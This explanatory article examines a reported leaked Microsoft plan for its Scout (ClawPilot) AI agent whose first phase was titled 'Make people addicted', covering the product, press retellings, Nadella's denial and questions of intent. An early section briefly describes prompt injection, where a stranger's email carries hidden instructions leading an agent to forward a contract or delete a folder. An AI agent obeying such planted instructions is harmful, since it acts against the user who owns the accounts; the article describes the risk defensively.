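# The leaked Microsoft plan to "make people addicted" to its Scout AI agent

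## What Scout is and how the story broke

Microsoft Scout is an AI agent for office work. Microsoft announced it on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual developer conference, as an "always-on personal agent" for customers of Microsoft 365, the subscription package that includes Outlook, Teams and Word. The same day, *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant*, an article on the independent news site 404 Media, reported that an internal planning document for Scout set out three phases, the first being "Make people addicted". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected that aim in a message to staff two days later.

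An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks itself. For example, an agent can send a meeting invitation that a chatbot would only draft. The surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, such as reading the calendar, searching a folder or sending an email. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, the program runs it and returns the result, and the process repeats until no steps remain. To do this, the agent needs access to the user's accounts and files, and its errors can reach other people, for example in an email it sends.

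### OpenClaw

Programmers already had agents of this sort, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, but OpenClaw brought the idea to a wider public in January 2026. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, had released the software the previous November. Fortune (2026) reported that he built it to help "manage his digital life". It is free and open source. Users download it, connect it to a model such as Claude or ChatGPT, and message it through WhatsApp or Telegram as they would a colleague. According to AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026), it can read and write files, run commands on the computer and control a browser, so it can reserve a hotel room or check in for a flight. It also saves past exchanges and draws on them later.

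For two months few people noticed the project. *Agents Unleashed* recounts that somebody posted it on the technology forum Hacker News in late January, and that within days more than 150,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, attributed its appeal to the fact that the agent was free, ran on the user's own device, and could use personal data and other applications with the user's permission, which made it more effective than an agent on somebody else's website. Fortune reported that OpenClaw was credited with a 14% jump in the shares of Cloudflare, whose infrastructure people used to connect to their agents securely. Steinberger changed the name twice in those weeks, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw, after Anthropic objected that the first was too close to Claude. He kept the lobster theme, which explains the code name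 Microsoft later chose.

The access that makes OpenClaw useful also makes it risky. If an agent reads incoming mail, a stranger can send it an email with hidden instructions for the model to follow, an attack called prompt injection. This usually makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but an agent that holds passwords may forward a contract or delete a folder. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly as saying that such agents require "punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building". AFP reported that Steinberger himself told non-experts to leave the tool alone. Nadella likened it to "a virus", according to the technology news site GeekWire, and Microsoft's Defender security team judged it "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". That guidance still stood in May, about a month after another Microsoft team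 began turning OpenClaw into a product.

### From Lobster to ClawPilot

Scout began as a household assistant. According to Microsoft's Command Line site for developers, long-time employee Omar Shahine saw the OpenClaw demonstrations early in 2026, suspected that many were party tricks, and began testing in his spare time how useful the software could be. He called the result Lobster. It had its own Apple ID and email address so he could text it from any device, and it handled travel arrangements and sent his family reminders. He first divided the work among three agents, each with its own security settings and tools, and was using nine agents after eight weeks.

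According to GeekWire, Shahine showed Lobster to Microsoft's AI Accelerator group on 26 February, and by 31 March he had a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365 under the name Project Lobster. In *Press*, a page that collects interviews and articles, Shahine describes this as a weekend project that became a career pivot.

Meanwhile, Jakob Werner, a Microsoft engineer, was working on ClawPilot, an OpenClaw-inspired desktop app that any Microsoft employee could use. Werner joined Shahine's small team, and the two efforts merged. According to 404 Media, the internal pilot began in March, but it must have been tiny for some weeks, since GeekWire reported more than 3,000 daily users on 1 May, up from 100 the week before.

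Microsoft already had agents in preview under Copilot, its general name for its AI assistants. Copilot Tasks was meant for consumers and Copilot Cowork for businesses. Shahine told GeekWire that neither worked around the clock with access to a person's whole life. For example, neither could order food for somebody stuck in back-to-back meetings or move a call that clashed with a family dinner. Project Lobster was meant to fill that gap for people with no technical background, which explains much of the engineering that followed. A hobbyist who installs OpenClaw takes on the risk personally, but a company that gives it to its finance department needs to know what the agent is allowed to access and who is responsible for what it does.

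### Scout as announced

In its launch post, Microsoft presented Scout as the first of its "Autopilots", a new category of agents that stay active in the background, have their own identity and act without a fresh prompt each time. Scout connects to Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, which gives it access to a user's chats, email, calendar, contacts and documents. Through a desktop app, it can also reach the browser and files on the user's computer. Most of the tasks the post lists involve coordination, such as finding a meeting time across time zones, preparing the papers for the meeting, blocking out hours before a deadline and pointing out a stalled decision. Scout gets its context from Work IQ, a Microsoft service that builds up a picture of how each person works.

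The separate identity was central to the pitch. Each agent was to have its own entry in Entra, the directory in which a company keeps its employees' accounts, so that its actions would appear under a known name and administrators could limit it as they would an employee. Shahine told WIRED, "Your company essentially hires your assistant" (quoted in McCall, *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*). The app that customers could install in June seems not to have had this identity yet. Microsoft's notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, states that Autopilots have their own identity, but later says that the Scout app runs on the user's device and "uses the user's identity to operate". Microsoft's FAQ is consistent with the second statement, since it says Scout can open only what the user's own account can open.

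"Always-on" also meant less in the preview than it suggests. Microsoft's user guide describes two ways Scout works unprompted. In "heartbeat" mode, the user writes a standing instruction, such as sorting the inbox, and Scout runs it every 15 minutes, half hour, hour or two hours, during the days and hours the user chooses. An "automation" is a single task with its own trigger, such as a set time (every Monday at nine) or a condition becoming true. Scout keeps a log of its heartbeat runs for the user to read. It also stores preferences and past decisions between conversations, and it can run agent skills, which are stored routines for jobs such as building a spreadsheet.

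Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email or posting in Teams, Scout pauses and shows what it is about to do. The user can approve the action, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which lets similar actions through in future. Scout runs harmless computer commands, such as listing files, immediately; it holds others, such as installing software, for approval; and it blocks destructive ones, such as formatting a disk. Nobody is present to approve anything during a heartbeat run, so Scout skips actions that would need approval, although the user can loosen the heartbeat settings. In its conference post, Microsoft (2026) promised that Scout would handle routine tasks "without asking". Under the default settings, this applied much more to reading, sorting and preparing material than to sending anything to other people.

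In June 2026, hardly anyone outside Microsoft could try Scout. It was an experimental release for a small private preview and for members of Frontier, the company's early-access programme, and it was off by default. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, an administrator first had to enrol the organisation in Frontier and switch the programme on. The administrator then had to configure a policy in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing work devices, and sign an attestation, because Scout can send data outside Microsoft 365 to services such as GitHub. Each user also needed a paid licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Anyone could download the app, but without all of this the sign-in failed, and the app gave no clear reason why. The vast majority of users whose habits Microsoft could observe were its own employees.

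### How the story broke

The news came out over five days.

- 2 June (Tuesday): Microsoft announced Scout. Brandom (2026), in *Microsoft launches Scout, an OpenClaw-inspired personal assistant*, covered the launch for TechCrunch at 11:02 a.m. Pacific time as an ordinary product story. 404 Media's report on the planning document, by Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg, carries a time stamp of 2:46 p.m. the same day.
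- 3 June: Android Authority's *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (2026) appeared at 3:45 a.m. Eastern time. Landymore (2026), in *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI*, followed at 1:04 p.m. on the science and technology site Futurism.
- 4 June: IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'* told the story again. The Information, a business news site, reported Nadella's message calling addiction "a non goal".
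- 5 June: Android Authority updated its article at 1:36 a.m. Eastern time with a statement from Microsoft, whose theme was "more time back". Battelle (2026), in *Should AI Be Addictive?*, discussed the affair later that day.
- 6 June: Okemwa (2026), in *Nadella claps back at claims Microsoft wants AI‑dependent users*, carried Nadella's denial to the readers of Windows Central.

404 Media is the only source for the document itself, so the number of headlines overstates the evidence. Android Authority, Landymore and IBTimes UK all credit 404 Media, quote the same passages and repeat the same remarks by the same two anonymous employees, and none of them describes seeing the document. Some of the retellings also use firmer wording than the original. Koebler and Maiberg wrote that 404 Media had "seen" the document, which leaves open whether they kept a copy. Landymore wrote that the site had "obtained"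 it, and IBTimes UK used the word "acquired".

That reporting fits what others had published independently. GeekWire had described ClawPilot, Project Lobster and Shahine's role in May, before the controversy. Microsoft's Command Line article names Shahine and Werner, the two executives who wrote the document according to 404 Media, as the people who built the product. Koebler and Maiberg were therefore probably looking at a real plan from the team behind the product. These other accounts do not independently confirm the words "make people addicted". The closest the original report comes to corroborating them is one of the anonymous employees, who knew ClawPilot and found the language "very troubling" but did not suggest that it was fake.

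The Information's article, the other piece of original reporting, covered the reaction. According to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan*, The Information obtained a message Nadella had written to about 50 of the company's top engineers. 404 Media's follow-up, *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, adds that the message linked to Futurism's retelling, which in turn linked to the original report naming the people who wrote the document.

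## What the leaked document says

Nobody appears to have published "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster" in full. The public has only the passages that 404 Media quoted and a few more words that appear in retellings, roughly 200 words in total, including a line from a second internal document. They cover the first phase of the plan, the product description and some claims about the product's early users. No wording from the two later phases is public.

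### The three phases

The plan appears under the subheading "ClawPilot Overall Plan". 404 Media quotes a line that summarizes it: "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform". In software, a platform is a product that other tools run on or connect to, as apps run on a phone. The line describes a single desktop app growing into a base for many kinds of agent work.

Phase one is titled "Make people addicted". The team is to "Continue shipping the standalone ClawPilot experience", which means continuing to release the app as a separate program. The team should also "Pilot the UX" (test how the app looks and responds), win more users, and create a "skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily". The passage ends, "This is already happening organically."

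"Skill" here almost certainly means agent skills, and "tool" the programs and services that the agent can operate. An employee might save one skill that files expenses and another that gathers the papers for Monday's meeting. The more skills employees save, the more of their weekly work they do through the app. Of the quoted sentences, this one comes closest to explaining how people would become "addicted". It also seems to come directly under the heading, because 404 Media's follow-up article prints the heading and the three sentences as one continuous passage.

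404 Media paraphrased phases two and three in a single sentence, saying they involve connecting ClawPilot to other AI tools and eventually adding new features. Android Authority repeated this without adding detail. The connections are presumably phase two and the features phase three, but 404 Media doesn't specify this or say whether the later phases mention addiction or dependence again.

When the plan to "make people addicted" was written, only Microsoft employees had ClawPilot. Landymore pointed out that if Microsoft wanted an addictive product, its own workforce would be hooked first. Microsoft's Command Line article described the June release as an extension of the employees' "early Microsoft Scout desktop experience" to customers in the Frontier programme. The first customers therefore received more or less the product that phase one is about.

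### Who wrote it, and for whom

The document lists Shahine and Werner as its authors. In its follow-up, 404 Media reported that Shahine's name is at the top. 404 Media called both executives, which fits Shahine, a corporate vice president, but Microsoft gives Werner's title as "Member of Technical Staff", which suggests an engineer rather than a senior manager.

According to a note in the document, it was "co-created turn-by-turn with AI. Human verified every sentence." A language model may therefore have suggested "make people addicted", or the slogan about the addictive app and the agentic platform. Landymore thought no reader of the document's "sludgy prose" would be surprised that AI helped write it. But it is hard to blame the model, because according to the note a person checked every sentence, including the heading of phase one.

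The product description says ClawPilot is for "knowledge workers" in finance, legal, operations, HR and similar departments, unlike the hobbyists who made OpenClaw popular. It says these workers "have never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal", the text window in which programmers type commands. The app runs on Macs and Windows computers, and it "sits alongside you, learns how you work, and acts on your behalf". Its listed jobs are managing the calendar, sorting the inbox, filing expenses, preparing meetings and running recurring workflows.

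### What the authors claimed about the pilot

According to the document, more than 1,000 Microsoft employees were using ClawPilot, including Satya Nadella. The tool had become "one of the most requested internal tools at Microsoft" with "No formal announcement, no marketing, no org-wide push". Shahine added that the team had seen "Daily Usage with High Retention and intensity of usage (chats, queries, workflows, skills)". Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a given time.

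The quotations include no figures for retention or intensity, and no measurement period. The claims also come from the team behind the product, in a plan to develop it further. The growth may have been less spontaneous than "organically" suggests, since 404 Media noted that Shahine had posted about ClawPilot several times on LinkedIn and on a personal blog, with screenshots. Still, the interest seems to have been real. Microsoft's Command Line article reports thousands of downloads within a couple of weeks, and so many employees submitted code that the team had to reject some of it.

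The plan was meant for accountants and HR staff, but the first employees to adopt ClawPilot may have had little in common with them, so the pilot may not show how the intended users would respond. People who contribute code to an app are comfortable with terminals, and TechSpot, a technology site, reported at the launch that the app was popular among Microsoft's developers.

The list of users shows that Nadella, the chief executive, had tried the app, but not that he had read the plan. After the leak, he told staff that he was unfamiliar with the document.

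### When they wrote it

The quoted passages are undated, but GeekWire's count of daily users rose from 100 to more than 3,000 in the week to 1 May. The count must have passed 1,000 that week, so the passage giving that figure probably dates from the last week of April, about five weeks before Microsoft announced Scout.

This date is an inference and could be off by some weeks. The document counts employees who were using the app, while GeekWire counted those who used it every day, a smaller group, so the total could have reached 1,000 earlier in April. The document could also be a later draft that kept an old figure. A date before the end of March is unlikely, because the title mentions Project Lobster and Shahine had moved into that job only by 31 March. A date long after 1 May is also unlikely, because a team proud of its growth would probably not have written 1,000 when it had 3,000.

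If the estimate is right, it weakens the claim of high retention. With only about 100 daily users a week earlier, most of the 1,000 had probably used ClawPilot regularly for a few days at most. "High Retention" could then describe a small group of early enthusiasts over several weeks, or a large group over several days. Neither would be strong evidence that ordinary office workers would still be using the app in the autumn. Later figures don't clarify retention either. TechSpot reported around 3,000 employees using the app in June, about the same as GeekWire's figure for 1 May. Growth may have stopped by then, or Microsoft may have been repeating a round number.

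### The second document and the security remark

404 Media also saw another internal document about ClawPilot. According to IBTimes UK, it describes the app as both a way to work faster and a stand-in that can take over some tasks completely. The document says ClawPilot is "not a smarter chatbot" because it acts on a real desktop and "keeps working when you are not watching".

That matches the "always-on" pitch Microsoft made in June. It also makes ClawPilot an odd fit for the usual sense of "addictive". Social media companies earn money while people look at the screen, whereas an agent that sorts the inbox during a meeting is useful because its owner can pay attention to the meeting.

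According to Notebookcheck's *AI addiction is Microsoft's primary ClawPilot goal, leaked documents reveal* (2026), the plan described security and compliance (following the laws and internal rules that govern a company's data) as important matters "to figure out moving forward". Notebookcheck objected that security should not be an open item for an app with access to sensitive accounts and documents.

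It is hard to tell from five words which questions were still open. At the start of May, Shahine told GeekWire that making the software safe for companies had to be the team's first job, and described plans to give each agent its own identity and mailbox. By June, Microsoft was presenting a finished design that treats the agent as untrusted and keeps its passwords and permissions out of its reach. Notebookcheck's criticism therefore applies best to the pilot. If the dating above is right, more than 1,000 employees were already giving the app access to their work mail and calendars while the document still listed security among the things to figure out.

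### What "addicted" could mean

Taken literally, the heading refers to compulsive use, in which people cannot control how much they use the app and carry on although it harms them. The best evidence for this reading is that the language of addiction appears twice, in the heading and in the phrase "addictive app", so it was not a single slip. The document also emphasizes "intensity of usage", measured in chats and queries, which fits a team that wanted people to use the app heavily as well as usefully.

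Little else in the quotations supports it. They don't mention harm, loss of control, or the features that apps use to hold attention, such as endless feeds or rewards for logging in every day. The tasks are chores, such as filing expenses. The games site Kotaku harshly criticized Microsoft's response, but it also dismissed the idea that anyone expected workers to sit at their desks for 18 hours a day, craving one more email.

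The phrase could also be product slang. People call a snack or a television series addictive when they like it a lot, and software teams talk about their own products in the same way. "This is already happening organically" fits this reading well, because if the phrase meant compulsion, the document would be reporting as good news that employees, possibly including the chief executive, were already becoming compulsive users. The boast about "one of the most requested internal tools" also describes a product that people like. Landymore treated the phrase partly as a blunder of wording and joked that a copywriter was in for a "stern talking to", but still called it "at best tone deaf, and at worst dangerously cynical".

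Slang explains the cheerful tone, but not the verb "depend". The document says agent skills and tools would make people "depend on it daily", referring to ClawPilot. This supports a third reading, in which "addicted" means that people come to rely on the agent for their ordinary work and would have trouble without it. Kotaku argued for this reading and considered it obvious.

Daily dependence has the strongest support in the text, because it is the only one of the three meanings that the document spells out. It is also compatible with the slang reading, since the writers may have chosen a joking word for a serious aim. The quotations do not settle how strong the dependence was supposed to be. "Depend on it daily" could describe the way office workers rely on email and the building's lifts, which nobody finds sinister. It could also describe workers who no longer know how to do the month-end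 report themselves, or who cannot move their stored routines to a rival product.

### How two employees took it

The two Microsoft employees who spoke anonymously to 404 Media disagreed about the language. The one who knew ClawPilot described the document as "saying the quiet part out loud". This employee saw "more and more addiction happening with AI chatbots and agents" and called addiction "something no product should be making a part of its build strategy".

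The other employee seemed unconcerned, suggesting that every large technology company ultimately aims to make its software "addicting". Luckily, this person added, Microsoft was "pretty bad at making addicting products" compared with some of its competitors.

The two disagreed about whether the aim was acceptable. The colleague who was troubled by the phrase thought it revealed a real aim, and the one who joked about it thought every company had the same aim. Neither suggested that the phrase was meant harmlessly or was badly worded. This counts slightly against the slang reading, since both knew how people talk inside Microsoft. But they are only two people, neither wrote the document, and 404 Media did not describe the one who joked as having any connection to ClawPilot.

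### Where the retellings go too far

404 Media described the document and quoted from it but did not publish it, so readers cannot check the heading against the pages around it. Several articles about the leak attribute more to the document than the quotations contain, and some are wrong about whether it was published. Miami Herald's *Microsoft reveals strategy to "addict" users to new Scout AI agent*, a story from the financial site TheStreet, states that 404 Media published the document. IBTimes UK wrote that the strategy had "surfaced online".

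Other retellings changed the content. IBTimes UK wrote of a "habit-forming utility for millions of users", but the only user figure reported from the document is the roughly 1,000 employees in the pilot. Notebookcheck called addiction the product's "primary goal", but "Make people addicted" is the title of the first phase in a sequence. It also wrote that the app's design makes users addicted and that their addiction then brings in more users. The quoted sentence lists testing the design and growing the user base as phase-one tasks, but doesn't link them as cause and effect. A caption on the same page states that Scout is meant to bind users to Windows, which is hard to reconcile with an app that also runs on Macs.

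The most widespread embellishment is that Microsoft planned to hold back features until people were hooked. It grew out of 404 Media's own summary that the plan was to make people addicted before rolling out additional functionality, which fairly describes the order of the phases. The Miami Herald turned this into "Build the habit first, then layer in the capabilities", which sounds like a deliberate tactic. Notebookcheck went further and wrote that functionality had only a secondary role in phase one.

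The quoted text suggests that Microsoft did not plan to withhold features until users were dependent. Phase one includes building the agent skills and tools that allow the app to do things. The team also started on the later phases without waiting for users to be hooked. At the beginning of May, while the pilot was still growing, GeekWire found the team already designing agents with their own mailboxes and their own presence in Teams, and a plug-in for Teams was available. Most product plans leave some features for later because a small team cannot build everything at once. Showing that Microsoft meant to withhold features would require a sentence making the later phases wait until users were dependent, and the published quotations contain no such sentence.

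## How Microsoft and Satya Nadella answered

Before publishing its article, 404 Media told Microsoft that it was writing about the phrase "make people addicted" and asked for comment, context and more information. Microsoft ignored the question about addiction and sent a link to its announcement of Scout. Shahine had written both the announcement and the text that 404 Media was asking about. Microsoft must have replied on launch day, because the announcement and the article both appeared on 2 June.

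Microsoft's reply may have been innocent, since a press office sends the same link to nearly everyone on launch day, and whoever replied may never have seen the plan. But if "addicted" was only office slang, this was the easiest time to say so. Microsoft did not, and it has not said so in any of its reported answers since.

### Nadella's message

Nadella's message to about 50 of Microsoft's top engineers became public two days later, on Thursday 4 June. He wrote that making people addicted "is absolutely a non goal!" and that, if anything, the company was "doing the exact opposite". He said Microsoft wanted AI that "empowers and adds real value to human endeavor and broad economic growth", and that its teams should be clear about this. "Not sure what this document is or who is writing and ..." he wrote, adding that those responsible "may want to go work elsewhere".

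It is unclear who "they" are. Probably one person wrote the plan and another leaked it, since Shahine and Werner had little reason to embarrass their own product on launch day. Nadella mentioned both acts in the same sentence, so his threat covers both people. The Decoder ran the headline that Nadella had torched "a VP's plan", but he named nobody in the lines the press has quoted. If he knew that the writer was the corporate vice president in charge of Scout, he was inviting the head of a newly launched product to resign in front of some 50 colleagues. It seems more likely that he did not know, or that he was mainly angry with the leaker.

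Nadella sent the message to staff, and The Information obtained the text, but some of the coverage made it sound like a public announcement. The Decoder wrote that he had acted "publicly", and Battelle that he had made "a very public point" of chastising his team. The message is somewhat better evidence of a real instruction than a public announcement would be, because the recipients were senior engineers who could change what their teams built. But anyone who writes to 50 people about a leak has to expect that the message may leak too. Kotaku thought it "perhaps very convenient" that the denial got out, but gave no evidence that Microsoft had released it on purpose.

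### The statement to the press

Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, gave The Information a statement, and Android Authority published a longer version early on 5 June. Microsoft described Scout as an agent for "helping people accomplish tasks more effectively — not encouraging dependency" and said, "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back." It also promised a "thoughtful approach to the rollout" and "clear choice and control" for users. In the longer version, it cited its Responsible AI principles.

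In the statement, Microsoft did not refer to the document or use any form of the word "addiction". It denied wanting more screen time, but the published passages never mention screen time. The closest they come is the boast about "intensity of usage". Kotaku, which took "addicted" to mean dependent, considered this denial an attempt to obfuscate. Android Authority was milder but also found the statement hard to reconcile with the plan, even for a tool meant to reduce screen time.

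The promise of choice and control has better support. In June, Scout was off by default and normally paused before sensitive actions. These controls limit what the agent can do, but they don't prevent dependence, since someone who can switch Scout off at any time may still struggle to file expenses without it.

### Was addiction a goal?

Nadella's denial is believable as a statement of company policy. As chief executive, he can decide what Microsoft's goals are, and after his message no team could present "make people addicted" as an aim he approved of. But the denial is wrong as a description of the plan the Scout team had already written, because phase one was titled "Make people addicted", whatever the writers meant by it. Nadella's request that teams be clear about the goal suggests he was not certain that they were. Whether a team's plan counts as the company's intent is a separate question.

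The phrase "the exact opposite" is harder to assess. Kotaku asked whether Microsoft was building an AI that it hoped everyone would hate and never use again. Nadella said AI should be valuable, but people tend to depend on tools because they are valuable. An agent that saves an accountant an hour a day is valuable and also hard to give up. The same product could therefore fit both Nadella's stated goal and the document's phase one.

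Of Microsoft's denials, the one about dependency fits the document worst. "Addicted" has a harmless reading, but the team wrote that it would build tools to make people "depend on it daily", which is close to what Microsoft said it was not encouraging. Microsoft could reasonably have argued that daily reliance on a useful tool differs from a dependency that harms the user, but it would have had to discuss the sentence in the plan.

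Microsoft also gave no evidence about how Scout affects its users. According to the plan, more than 1,000 employees were already using the app, so the company could at least have asked them how much time they were saving. A figure for hours saved would have let outsiders examine the claim of "more time back."

### Did Nadella know the document?

404 Media replied to Nadella in an article whose headline said he was "Looking for Guy Who Did This", a reference to an internet joke about a culprit who joins the search for the culprit. The article's main point was that 404 Media's first report had already said Shahine and Werner wrote the plan. Shahine, whose title was "Corporate Vice President of Microsoft Scout", had also described his role many times on LinkedIn and his blog. He had "imagined, pitched, and brought Scout to fruition". 404 Media concluded that Nadella either could not read or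 did not know what was happening with one of his company's most prominent products.

This shows that Nadella could have found out within minutes who wrote the plan, but not that he had ever seen it. The link he attached suggests how he might have missed the names. It led to Landymore's article on Futurism, which opens by jokingly blaming the phrase on an unnamed copywriter. A reader who followed the link from there to 404 Media's original report would have been asked to register for free before reaching the names.

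Landymore's article says Nadella was among the more than 1,000 employees using the tool. If Nadella read the page he linked to, he knew the document was about an app he had reportedly used. But he said only that he didn't know the document, and a chief executive can easily try an app without reading the plan of the small team behind it. According to the plan, ClawPilot had spread without a company-wide push, which also suggests that top management was not closely involved in promoting it. Nobody has reported that Nadella received the plan or attended a meeting about it.

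Nadella may also not have meant "not sure who is writing this nonsense" literally. He may have known who wrote the plan and been expressing contempt. Kotaku took this view and wrote that he "feigned disbelief". The message is too short to rule this out, but Kotaku's only evidence was that Nadella was on the list of users and that the plan's authors were senior, and neither fact shows that he had read the plan.

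### What "nonsense" meant

Nadella could have meant that the document was false, or that it was real and its ideas were foolish. MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* came closer to the first meaning by reporting that he had called "the information in the leaked document" nonsense. His own wording favours the second, because it refers to leaking, which requires an existing document, and to leaving a job at Microsoft, which an outside forger would not have.

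In its reported answers, in June and since, Microsoft has not called the document forged, altered or misquoted. It could have done so when 404 Media asked about the exact phrase before publishing, when Shaw gave his statement after the phrase had spread widely, or when Kotaku later asked the company to clear up the contradictions. Microsoft could very easily have denounced a fake plan that embarrassed a new product on launch day. Independent reporting on the team also fits the document, which makes forgery unlikely. Microsoft's silence on the document's authenticity does not prove that it is genuine, since companies often refuse to discuss leaked papers.

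404 Media complained that Microsoft had "attacked our report" inside the company and to another outlet. That complaint is a little too strong, judging by the quoted words. Nadella attacked the document and whoever wrote and leaked it, and Shaw described the product's purpose. Neither disputed any specific fact in 404 Media's report.

### Correction or damage control

The Decoder treated Nadella's message as a real rebuke to a subordinate. Battelle thought Nadella was "wise to distance himself early, loudly, and often", because criticism of addictive design was spreading from social media to AI, but described Shaw's follow-up as "damage control mode". Kotaku applied the same label to the whole response, and MediaPost wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to disown" the idea. MediaPost's account is less reliable, since it wrongly says The Information reported on the document before 404 Media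 saw it. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella denies claims Microsoft wants to "make people addicted" to AI* (2026) took no side, calling it "impossible to tell what's true or false".

Commentators quoted different parts of the message. Battelle quoted the lines about Microsoft's goals and stopped just before Nadella wrote that he was not sure what the document was. On their own, those lines make Nadella look like an executive correcting his staff. 404 Media and Kotaku focused on the lines about the document, which make him look either badly informed or insincere.

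Battelle and Kotaku also gave different reasons why a company would want addicted users. Battelle linked addictive design to advertising, which pays more the longer people look at a screen. Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies, so on this view it has little to gain from addiction and Nadella's denial is easy to accept. Kotaku expected AI companies to recover their enormous spending by making customers dependent and then raising prices, which doesn't require advertising. It pointed to recent price rises for programmers who use Claude and Copilot. Kotaku's explanation fits an office agent better, because Microsoft sells its office software by subscription, but a commercial motive doesn't show that Nadella was lying about his aims.

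Nadella may have sincerely disliked the phrase and also wanted the headlines to stop. If he meant the message as a correction, it should have had some effect on Scout or on the people running it.

### What became of the authors

Shahine, whose name came first on the plan, seems to have kept his job. His author page on Microsoft's website, *Omar Shahine posts*, still described him on 7 August 2026 as a corporate vice president who "leads Microsoft Scout". This is modest evidence, since companies can be slow to update such pages, but Microsoft would probably have corrected the name of a new product's head within two months. According to the same page, Shahine has spent more than 25 years at Microsoft and led the Word team before Scout, so he presumably knew how "make people addicted" would sound to customers.

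Neither Shahine nor Werner appears to have commented publicly on the document, though they could best explain what "addicted" meant and how much of the wording came from the language model. No outlet appears to have reported that either of them left the company.

Shahine has kept his leadership role, which suggests that Nadella's remark about working elsewhere was not a serious threat to him. Nadella may have decided that only the wording was wrong, or he may have meant the leaker. He could also have reprimanded Shahine in private. A revised plan for Scout that targeted, for example, hours saved instead of daily dependence would be much better evidence of a correction than a resignation.

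### The draft code of conduct

In September, three months after the leak, Microsoft AI published a draft of general rules, *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), for the MAI models, which Microsoft develops itself. *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026) opened a public consultation on the draft. News coverage linked the draft to the debate over slowing AI development rather than to the leak. In *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, Bishop (2026) reported it for GeekWire alongside calls for a slowdown from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk.

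According to Bishop, the draft forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. These rules protect people's ability to stop an AI system. The worry about Scout is that people might find it too hard to work without it, even if they are able to stop using it. A model could obey all of these rules inside an app that a team designed to make people "depend on it daily".

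The code also binds only Microsoft's own models, not the models from other companies that Microsoft hosts, as Hennis (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. It would therefore apply to Scout only when Scout runs on an MAI model. Even then, a code for models has limited influence over the surrounding product, and much of phase one concerned that product, such as the app's design and the agent skills that employees save in it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but according to THE Journal, a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

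## Whether the document shows Microsoft's intent

In the headline of its first report, 404 Media wrote that "Microsoft wants" to make people addicted, but in the article it attributed the goal more narrowly to "the people developing the product". A team in a company as large as Microsoft can easily want something that the company has never decided to do.

"Microsoft wants" can mean at least three things. It can refer to what Shahine and Werner hoped for when they wrote the plan, to a plan that the team building Scout has agreed to and organizes its work around, or to a company policy that the leadership sets or approves and other teams also have to follow.

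An author's aim, a team's plan and company policy require different evidence. A signed document is good evidence of its author's aim. Meeting minutes, a list of assigned tasks or a target for daily use would show that a team had adopted the plan. Company policy would appear in instructions from Nadella or his deputies, or in bonuses that depended on how often people used the app.

### The argument from the document

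The argument that the document shows Microsoft's intent has four premises: the head of the product wrote it, it is a plan and not a joke in a chat, the document says a human checked every sentence, and the product shipped. All four are more or less true, but each is weaker evidence of intent than it seems.

Shahine's position gives the document much of its weight. If a junior designer had written "Make people addicted", it would show only what that designer hoped for, but Shahine has a large say in what the Scout team builds. A chief executive can't approve every feature of every product, so in practice a product head's plans are often the company's plans. Nadella disowned the aim in June, but if he had never heard of the plan, as he said, he can't have rejected it in April, when the team probably wrote it.

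The document has "Plan" in its title, three phases and a list of tasks, so it is better evidence of intent than a line from a chat, which can make a harmless team look sinister when quoted out of context. Still, managers turn down many plans, and nobody has reported who received this one or whether they agreed to it. It may have been a pitch, since the boasts about demand and retention read like a request for more staff or money, and pitches tend to exaggerate. But phase one hardly needed anyone's approval, because much of it described work the team was already doing. The team was to "continue" releasing the app, and people's daily dependence on it was "already happening".

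The note about human checking makes the wording harder to disown even if a language model suggested it, just as a manager who signs a letter is responsible for what it says even if an assistant drafted it. Still, approving a phrase is weaker evidence of a considered aim than coming up with it. "Verified" may also mean only that somebody checked the facts, and a heading like this one contains none. However, the idea appears in three places, and whoever checked the text would have had to miss it each time.

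The remaining premise, that the product shipped, is the weakest. Microsoft would have released Scout whatever the plan's first heading said, and nobody has traced a feature to the phrase. The June version was off by default and asked permission before sending an email, which doesn't fit well with an aim of getting people hooked. Its memory and stored agent skills could make people depend on it, but they are also ordinary parts of a useful agent, and OpenClaw already saved past exchanges before Microsoft got involved. If the team had compared two designs and kept the one that brought more people back each day, that would be evidence of a link.

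The document is therefore good evidence that the people who wrote it wanted users to rely on ClawPilot daily, and fair evidence that their team was already working towards this. It is poor evidence of company policy, and the only direct statement from the top of Microsoft contradicts it.

### What internal documents have proved in court

In the American social media cases of 2026, internal documents mattered more as proof of what companies knew than of what they wanted. The best example is a Los Angeles lawsuit against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately designed both services to be addictive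 and knew they were harming young people.

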